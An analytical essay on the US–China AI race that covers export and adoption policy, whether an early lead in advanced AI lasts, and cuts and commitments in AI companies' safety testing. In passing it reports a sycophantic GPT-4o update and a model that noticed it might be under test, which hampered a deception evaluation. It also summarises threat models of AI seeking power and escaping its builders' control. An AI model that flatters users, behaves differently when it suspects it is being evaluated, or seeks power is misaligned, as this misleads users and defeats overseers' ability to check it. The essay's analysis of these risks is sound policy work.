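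The government's main tool for gaining market share is a program that promotes packages of American AI technology abroad. Trump had already repealed a rule limiting AI exports, which Kratsios criticized in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) for putting partners such as India in a "second tier". By July 2026 the export program had received 78 applications, three times as many as officials had expected (IANS, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). Commerce Department official David Fogel called it "a race America has to win". In November the department chose the first 33 packages and invited companies to apply, from the end of the month, for help with particular foreign sales (Sina, *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案*, 2026).

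Applications are a poor measure of adoption. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the government might approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Fogel used the language of a race with one winner to describe a sales program, even though a country that comes second in sales can still sell a great deal.

### China's targets

China's government publishes percentage targets for AI adoption. Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* lists them as AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027, 90% by 2030 and 100% by 2035. It attributes them to the five-year plan for 2021–2025, but the first two figures match the "AI Plus" initiative that China's State Council set out in August 2025. In that initiative, the percentages refer to the use of AI agents and smart devices. The State Council gave no percentage for 2035 but promised an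 "intelligent economy" and an "intelligent society".

These targets are vaguer than they look, since a factory could count as using AI whether it installed one camera to spot defects or rebuilt its whole production line. Officials who have to report progress by 2027 have reason to count generously and to hurry. The FDA's deadlines seem to have made some drug reviews less careful even though the agency had no competitor, and a deadline for adoption could make hospitals or factories less careful too.

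There are already signs of this in Chinese hospitals. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, admire how quickly DeepSeek's models spread to 260 hospitals in nearly every province. But in April 2025 medical researchers including Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University asked in *JAMA* whether this was "too fast, too soon". They worried that doctors would rely on plausible but wrong answers. DeepSeek's low price drove the rush as much as government policy did, and the AI Plus targets came later, so the case shows the risk of quick adoption in general more than the effect of a deadline.

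China's five-year plan for 2026–2030 makes "embodied AI" a target industry. Embodied AI is AI in machines that act in the physical world, such as robots and self-driving cars.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan argues that China mostly isn't in a first-to-milestone race. He thinks Chinese companies compete to make AI cheaper to run, to get it used widely, and to build it into physical products. They give away most of their leading models, and people have now downloaded Chinese models from the website Hugging Face more often than American ones. Chan's view is close to Jeffrey Ding's idea of a diffusion marathon, with China running it.

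Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought that today's methods would probably not be enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They think the race to AGI is real but is between American companies.

Spending fits this account. Chan reports that four American companies announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, while another Brookings article puts Alibaba's planned spending at just over $53 billion across three years. China's import policy is more revealing. When the United States allowed sales of the H200 chip, the Chinese government limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought coming first mattered enormously, would probably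 have bought every chip it could get.

The first evidence on the other side comes from company leaders. Chan himself names two exceptions, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu. Liang has said for years that DeepSeek's goal is AGI. Wu said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and would be only a step toward superintelligence. These exceptions matter because DeepSeek and Alibaba make some of the most widely used Chinese models.

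There are signs of official interest too. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Many translators render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would cover ChatGPT. A month later, the city of Beijing published measures to support it. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue that Chinese state-backed institutes are pursuing AGI by other routes, including AI modeled on the brain and AI that learns by acting in the world. If they are right, the robots that Chan counts as adoption may also be part of an attempt to reach AGI.

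Chan and his allies seem right about what the Chinese government has been paying for, and their critics seem right that some leading companies want more than adoption. It is less clear whether the government chose its priorities freely. Chan says that a lack of chips and money partly explains them, and a country that can't win one race has good reason to enter another. That constraint is loosening. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained a competitive model in 2026 entirely on Chinese chips. AI has also improved so much since Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke made their case in 2025 that Chinese leaders may have changed their minds.

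### Who is ahead in adoption?

If China is racing on adoption, it isn't clear that it is winning. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by Richard Gray and Michael Gary, sets three surveys side by side:

| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use overall | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
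| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China leads in the first survey, the United States leads in the third, and the second is a tie. Even within a survey, the leader can depend on the measure. In the first, American organizations were slightly more likely to have fully implemented AI. In the third, the United States leads per person, but Gray and Gary calculate that China has about 150 million working-age users, compared with 58 million in the United States. China is much further ahead in industrial robots, with about 2 million in its factories in 2024 compared with fewer than 400,000 in American ones, though a robot doesn't necessarily use much AI.

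A country's adoption of AI is also different from the adoption of its AI products. Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen model. This raises American adoption but lowers American models' market share, so the United States would move forward by a measure like China's and backward by Sacks's.

Nobody can therefore declare a winner in a diffusion race. No one has to panic about a rival finishing first, but a politician who wants to claim that the country is falling behind can always find a survey to support the claim.

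### When rivals misread each other

In the years after Sputnik, Americans overestimated the Soviet Union's progress on missiles. Many politicians, including Kennedy in his 1960 campaign, warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. Some Air Force officers expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In September 1961, with the help of photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably even lower, and the United States was already ahead.

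The Soviet bluff, and American belief in it, left both countries in more danger. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, many more than the Soviet force of 1961 could have justified. In October 1961 an American official publicly described how far behind the Soviet Union was, and historians think this embarrassment was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

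The Manhattan Project, which American officials now hold up as a model, also began as a race against a rival that wasn't fully competing. Its founders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort. By the end of 1944, American investigators had captured papers showing that Germany had no bomb. The work continued, now with Japan as the target, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. Learning the truth about a rival doesn't necessarily end a race, because by then there may be other reasons to continue the project.

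In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms facing a moderate danger may race only because each expects the other to, so a mistaken belief about a competitor can start a race. Governments in the same position would do the same. If American leaders wrongly believe that Beijing is racing to AGI, they have a reason to race too, which would then give Chinese leaders a reason to start.

Assuming that a rival is holding back when it isn't would also be a mistake, but in Fudenberg and Koh's example it costs the leading firm only about 1.5% of its earnings. The loss would be much larger if a small lead turned out to be decisive, so people who expect AGI to give its first builder a permanent advantage are being consistent when they assume the worst about China.

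American politicians who say the US is racing Beijing to AGI are probably right about some Chinese companies but wrong, or at least premature, about the Chinese government. A Chinese official could easily make a similar mistake about Washington. American companies say they want to build superintelligence, and a commission has asked Congress for a Manhattan Project. The Commerce Department is setting up a National SI Center, which someone who knew only its name might take for a secret laboratory. According to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026), the center will help American companies export their products.

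The missile gap is an imperfect parallel, because people in 1960 disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and satellites could settle that. The dispute about China is mostly over what its leaders want. Satellites can find a data center, but they can't show whether it is serving customers or training a model meant to be AGI. The Soviet missile lead was also imaginary, whereas Chinese AI companies are close behind U.S. ones, by several months or somewhat more according to Brookings.

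### Race language and government safety work

There is evidence that officials use the race as an argument against safety rules, but no one seems to have shown that governments spend less on AI safety because they think they are in a race. To show this, a researcher would need to compare yearly government spending on AI testing and safety research across countries or periods with more and less talk of racing.

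Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which took first place in a ranking of models that write code for websites. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks responded by attacking bans on new data centers and a proposal for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that AI companies also use the specter of Chinese AGI to lobby against oversight. Fortune (2026) found that advocates of deregulation tend to justify it as necessary to keep pace with China.

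It is harder to show that these arguments changed policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days to test new models before release, but the final version reduced this to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump began the order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by crediting the American lead partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Fear of losing to China could explain the shorter testing period, but companies' objections could explain it just as well, since companies dislike delays whether or not China is behind them.

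The administration's general dislike of regulation is another explanation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by promising American "dominance across many domains". A president who opposed regulation for other reasons might have done the same and used China as a pretext.

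Race language has also accompanied safety work. Officials who want to win a race may decide that an accident would make them lose. The July 2025 strategy invokes the space race, but it also prioritizes evaluating AI models, researching how they work internally and guarding against biological weapons, according to a summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. Even in its weaker form, the June 2026 order required agencies to expand their oversight of advanced AI, and in September six companies agreed to voluntary safety terms with the White House.

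The American evidence gives little support to the idea that racing for adoption makes a government more careful. Sacks, who cited the race to argue against pre-release approval, defined winning as market share. So did Krishnan, whom Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) described as "brushing aside fears of unchecked AI development". As the rival hypothesis predicts, if the aim is to sell as much as possible before a competitor does, testing delays a product and loses sales.

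China already has a form of the approval that Sacks said would lose the race, and its companies have nearly caught up anyway. Since August 2023 they have had to pass a government security review and register most chatbots before offering them to the public. But the review is largely about political content, so a model could pass it and still be dangerous in other ways.

Klaassen and McDonald make the best case that adoption should reward caution. They argue that people won't use AI they don't trust, so countries that want wide adoption need independent testing and open rules. They cite a survey in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But they attribute the Chinese public's trust to decades in which new technology visibly improved daily life, not to strict testing of AI. People who already trust a technology have less reason to ask whether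 anyone has tested it, so users may put the least pressure on AI developers to be careful in the country where adoption is easiest.

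## Whether the first to build advanced AI keeps its lead

Americans who want to keep chips from China and those who want to sell them disagree partly about how much the first to build advanced AI would gain. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that much of Washington's strategy rests on the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage, and that the only rational plan is therefore to go as fast as possible and deny China the technology. If the advantage is permanent, the value of coming second (V₂) is close to zero, and each week of testing puts a huge prize at risk. If the runner-up can catch up within months, a developer that skips a test gains at most a few months' lead.

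### The case for a lasting lead

The argument that the first developer would keep its lead depends on AI taking over AI research. A small lead would then grow into a large one, and the leader would turn it into economic or military power before anyone caught up.

In November 2026 METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. A Chinese account of the study, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), says METR used an index that combined many tests, most of them with checkable answers. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed.

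Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used these figures to revise the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group whose worked example Gan borrowed. AI's 80% share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

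These forecasts depend heavily on one company's figures. Under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, METR's speed-up ranges from 2.9 times down to only 1.1 times. The public version of the study also leaves out the evidence for METR's view that growth in computing power can't explain the change.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) explains how a lead might grow. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and this advantage matters more as AI does more of the research. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025, compared with 15% for China. Anthropic cites an analysis suggesting that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

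Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the US government has tightened its chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't have comparable models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the government has not acted, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by using them more widely. American companies are ahead in both, so even Anthropic doesn't think arriving first guarantees a lasting lead. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. The company would gain commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

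Anthropic expects that a government could field some new military capabilities within weeks of getting a better model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports more extreme fears, such as AI that could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build a perfect missile defense. Either could leave the rival's nuclear weapons unable to deter an attack. But the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he thinks even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

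### Months ahead and points ahead

A lead can grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose two companies follow the same path, and each one's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. If the leader reaches a certain point in January and the follower reaches it in July, the follower will then speed up exactly as the leader did and stay six months behind. But the gap in capability will widen as progress gets faster. On METR's index, a six-month lead was about 7.5 points at the old pace and is about 14.5 at the new one.

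For the lead to grow in time as well, the leader must have something the follower will still lack when it reaches the same point, such as more chips, or the follower's research must stall for some other reason. If the leader works at 1.7 times the old pace for a year while the follower stays at the old pace, a six-month lead grows to about 14 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower can buy, copy or steal the AI that speeds up the leader's research, the lead will shrink.

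A lead that stays at six months might still be decisive, but only if the leader can do something in those six months that its rival can't later undo.

### Reasons to expect others to catch up

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no country will have a lasting advantage in AI models. They think secrets will get out because hundreds of thousands of people, mostly at private companies, know how to work on AI. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind. They don't think a lead of a few months would be critical even with AGI, because its benefits would come only as it diffused.

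*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a Foreign Affairs essay, applies similar reasoning to American policy. According to Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025), the essay argues that Washington and Silicon Valley are so entranced by superintelligence that the United States could neglect AI adoption and fall behind China.

In an interview, *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the economist Jason Furman makes a more qualified case. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster. Racing drivers care whether a car can do 500 miles an hour, but most people don't need more than 100. He also notes that people joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas chatbot users don't need to use the same one as their friends and can switch fairly easily. Investors still seem to expect one company to take most of the AI market, as Facebook did in social networking.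 Furman also expects the United States and China to keep copying each other.

He makes a large exception for cybersecurity and espionage, where "the second best just may not work". In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with the same model could have exploited those bugs. But such an advantage can expire, because a bug is useless to an attacker once it is fixed.

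CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, assumes that AGI is coming and asks what it would do for the country that built it. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would have to put it to work on valuable tasks at a reasonable cost. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power. It does not rank them by speed, but speed determines whether a short lead matters:

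| How AGI could change a country's power | What a lead of a few months might be worth |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and production | Little, since companies take years to reorganize |
| Influence over the world's information | Some, though users can switch |
| New military capabilities | Possibly a lot in cyberattacks, less for weapons that factories must build |
| Loss of control over AI | Less than nothing, because the leader reaches the danger first |
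| Political effects | Unclear, since job losses could divide the leading country |

CNAS hedges on whether the runner-up can recover. It recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, which assumes that recovery is possible. It also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from building AGI, which makes sense only if the runner-up might not recover.

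### How long leads have lasted

Leads among American companies have been short. Google topped Artificial Analysis's ranking for less than three weeks in the fall of 2026. In July, *FP! Week In Review #41* put Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until the month before.

According to an essay in Foreign Affairs, American companies have roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have around 10%. Despite this sevenfold advantage, the American lead is so far only several months. Anthropic blames the short lead on smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This may well be true, but it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is hard to keep to oneself.

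There are signs of faster progress at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. METR calculated from this record, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from the resources used to train it, would suggest a slowdown. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because a lower loss doesn't translate directly into better work. If both companies are speeding up, neither is necessarily pulling away from the other, though the gap between them and slower competitors could still grow.

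### Why the past is a poor guide

Competitors caught up in the past while people did most of the research and companies sold access to models close to their best. A company with a superhuman AI researcher might keep it for its own use. Competitors then couldn't distill the model because they couldn't query it, and public rankings might not show how far ahead the company was. Toner suggests that people who have this change in mind name fully automated AI research as the threshold, rather than AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, though they expect limits on computing power and real-world data to slow it down.

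In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan explains one of these limits. He thinks AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, which takes time however clever it is. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asks in reply whether better AI could instead learn in areas where data are easy to collect and apply those lessons elsewhere. The limit matters less for AI research than for most jobs, because AI companies can run many of the experiments on their own computers.

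It is less clear how much computing power those experiments need. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* relays the argument that smarter researchers can get more out of the same chips. About half of AI's progress since 2020 came from better algorithms, so if AI made algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress would be about five times as fast even without more chips. Anthropic, by contrast, says finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power.

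Each view weakens part of the case for a lasting lead. If Anthropic is right, a shortage of chips would hold China back, but it would also limit how fast the leader could pull away. If research needs few extra chips, the leader could improve very rapidly, but so could a rival that stole its AI. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies build a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. With the model, China could run the same AI researchers as the leader. The forecasters most confident that AI will soon automate research are therefore unsure that the first country to do it could keep the technology to itself, and they want companies to slow down rather than race.

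### Winning a system nobody can control

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, because the assumptions that make it worth winning also make it extremely dangerous. An AI that could overpower a nuclear-armed country could probably overpower the people who built it. A rival that expected to lose everything would have reason to attack before the leader finished. If the leader kept control of the AI, a few people in the winning country could use it against everyone else, including their fellow citizens.

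*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI would seek power for itself by 2043. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to give an AI that does research better than humans the goals they intend. If they are right, the first company to build such an AI could lose control of it and gain nothing from winning the race.

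But a country could accept all this and still choose to race if it thought losing would be bad enough. In an invented example, two countries are equally likely to finish first, and the winner has a 90% chance of keeping control. If one country rushes, its chance of finishing first rises to 60%, but the chance of keeping control falls to 80%, whichever country wins. If that country values a controlled victory at 1, a loss of control at 0, and a controlled victory by its rival at L, then rushing is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4L) and not rushing is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5L). Rushing is the better choice only if L is below about 0.23, meaning the country thinks a controlled victory by its rival would be less than a quarter as good as its own.

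Some officials might well think that. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. A belief in permanent advantage is dangerous even if it is false, because people who hold it will put L close to zero and rush, although the runner-up might have caught up within a year.

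Another reply is that a lead gives a developer time for safety work. A country that is six months ahead can do up to six months of extra testing before its rival catches up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead so that it could "cash in" part of its lead on safety work when AI became dangerous. Anthropic similarly warns that companies in a close race would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports this, but chance decides who leads in that model, whereas a real company may have to neglect safety to get ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan also assumes that China would not attack first and that the US government would be willing to give up its lead for the sake of safety after racing to get it.

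## What has happened to safety investment at AI companies

Outsiders learn about most cuts to safety work at AI companies from leaks and former employees, and about most increases from the companies' own announcements. Much of the record concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps because people there talk more rather than because the two companies are less careful than their competitors. The record still shows roughly what has happened to testing time, resources and willingness to delay.

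### From six months to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. No competitor had a similar product on sale when those tests began. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months, which alarmed Google into moving faster. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in AI products and had created a "green lane" to speed up its fairness and ethics reviews.

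By 2024 OpenAI was hurrying too. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Insiders told The Washington Post that OpenAI had fitted its new tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a date its leaders had set, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the Post that a week was long enough but called the timing "squeezed", according to the Sun Journal. A spokeswoman quoted in Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", and the company pointed out that more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model.

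A week of safety testing may well have been enough for GPT-4o, which was mainly faster and cheaper than its predecessor, not much more capable. It is more worrying that OpenAI chose a launch date and planned a party before it had the results, because leaders who have done so will want much stronger evidence before they stop a launch. NASA's managers similarly wanted strong evidence from Morton Thiokol's engineers before they would delay the launch of *Challenger*.

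In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check a model for safety. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The model was o3, and according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI shortened the tests to keep pace with releases from Meta, Google and xAI. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had relatively little time to do so.

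OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is plausible, and the structural genomics groups were also quick without being careless. But a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. Automated tests are better at repeating questions somebody has already thought of than at finding dangers nobody expected.

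A smaller failure that same month shows that customers' preferences can weaken a test even when nobody shortens it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, and the new version flattered people and agreed with almost anything they wrote. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because users in a trial had liked it. OpenAI withdrew it within days, after public ridicule, and later admitted that it had been wrong to listen to the trial users. It also promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch. Customers' complaints could correct this mistake because flattery is easy to see and the harm was mostly small.

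The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic published a safety document, called a system card, with its model Claude Opus 4.6. In it, Anthropic admitted that its engineers had used the model to repair the tests and analyze the results "under time pressure". Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deceptive behavior in AI, received an early version less than two weeks before the release. Because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much. Apollo gave no formal verdict.

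Governments and evaluators have since gained more access, though not always more time. In May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August, the White House met with four companies to go over a voluntary scheme that lets them submit models up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, 2026). METR's 11-week study of Anthropic in the fall measured the pace of research, not whether a model was safe to sell.

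Anthropic has also begun to host what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will stay independent. He argues that supervisors who work inside banks have the government behind them, whereas these evaluators would be poorly paid, work alongside the people they check, and soon apply for jobs at the company. Many of the Boeing employees who checked its aircraft on behalf of the FAA felt under pressure, which supports his argument. But embedded evaluators could at least see how long a test lasted and whether anyone cut it short, which outsiders now learn only from leaks.

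### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, which is the most specific promise about safety resources that any AI company has made.

The team never got close to that, according to six people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024. They said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips, and that nobody had explained what the promise meant. It could have meant a fifth of the total every year, 5% a year for four years, or most of it at the end.

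Both of the team's leaders resigned within days of GPT-4o's launch, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The Sun Journal also quoted another former employee, William Saunders, who described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date. Neither man had a reason to flatter OpenAI, and Leike soon joined a competitor, but their complaints match what the anonymous sources said. Leike blamed products, not a race to AGI, for drawing attention away from safety.

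Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its computing power set aside for safety would have shrunk quickly. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported in early 2026 that its computing capacity had grown from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is about 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity. Promising the same share of future capacity would have committed far more computing power to safety.

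Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. OpenAI as a whole was growing fast at the time. But these figures are one person's count, and they leave out people who worked on the safety of existing products.

There is still no good figure for the share of staff, money or computing power that any leading AI company spends on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims only that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, reducing and publicizing the risks. A published figure would also be easy to inflate, because a lot of work serves both safety and commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as safety spending or as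 product development.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Several companies have reserved the right to lower their standards if a competitor does. Four days after the Financial Times report on o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the document that lists the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its decision to adopt some planned protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

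These clauses resemble the conditional strategy in Han and colleagues' game, where a developer copies its competitor's last move. The strategy can keep everyone safe if developers expect others to copy them, but it can also let one careless company lower the standard for all. Only a release can trigger OpenAI's clause, which is an advantage because outsiders can see releases.

Anthropic's original promise was stricter. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause if its models were becoming dangerous faster than it could put protections in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set capability levels and the protections each required,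 and that Anthropic had to have the protections ready before it reached the next level. By late 2024, Anthropic had added an exception that allowed it to lower the requirements if a competitor passed one of these levels without equivalent protections.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,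 that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the announcement. It had found it very hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also cited a RAND report that called the strongest standard of security against hostile states "currently not possible", and complained that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

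A company with no competitors would also face some of these difficulties. But it could have waited for the trial to end before training its next model, so the race made even the scientific problem worse.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI company's safety promises as worthless. These critics can point to Anthropic's own account, in which the company writes that it met the policy's requirements for existing models "at reasonable costs", but that the higher levels might be impossible to meet alone. Anthropic therefore kept its promise while doing so was manageable and dropped it before it could become difficult to keep, which makes this the clearest retreat on willingness to delay by any AI company.

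Anthropic did replace the promise with narrower ones. They apply to what it calls highly capable models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
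- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match them, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor finds a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first of these is close to what Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts, since a leader there can afford more safety when it is further ahead. The trouble is that leads among American companies have lasted weeks or months, so the condition may never hold. The second fails if a single competitor is careless or secretive. Since METR's study suggests that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably, the company may not be far from the models these promises are about. (Anthropic has revised the policy three times since February, according to Anthropic,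 most recently in May.)

### Anthropic slows down

Nine months after dropping the promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and better aligned, meaning more reliable in doing what people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

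*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) lists several other steps. Anthropic had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model until it had tested the model further. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making AI more capable.

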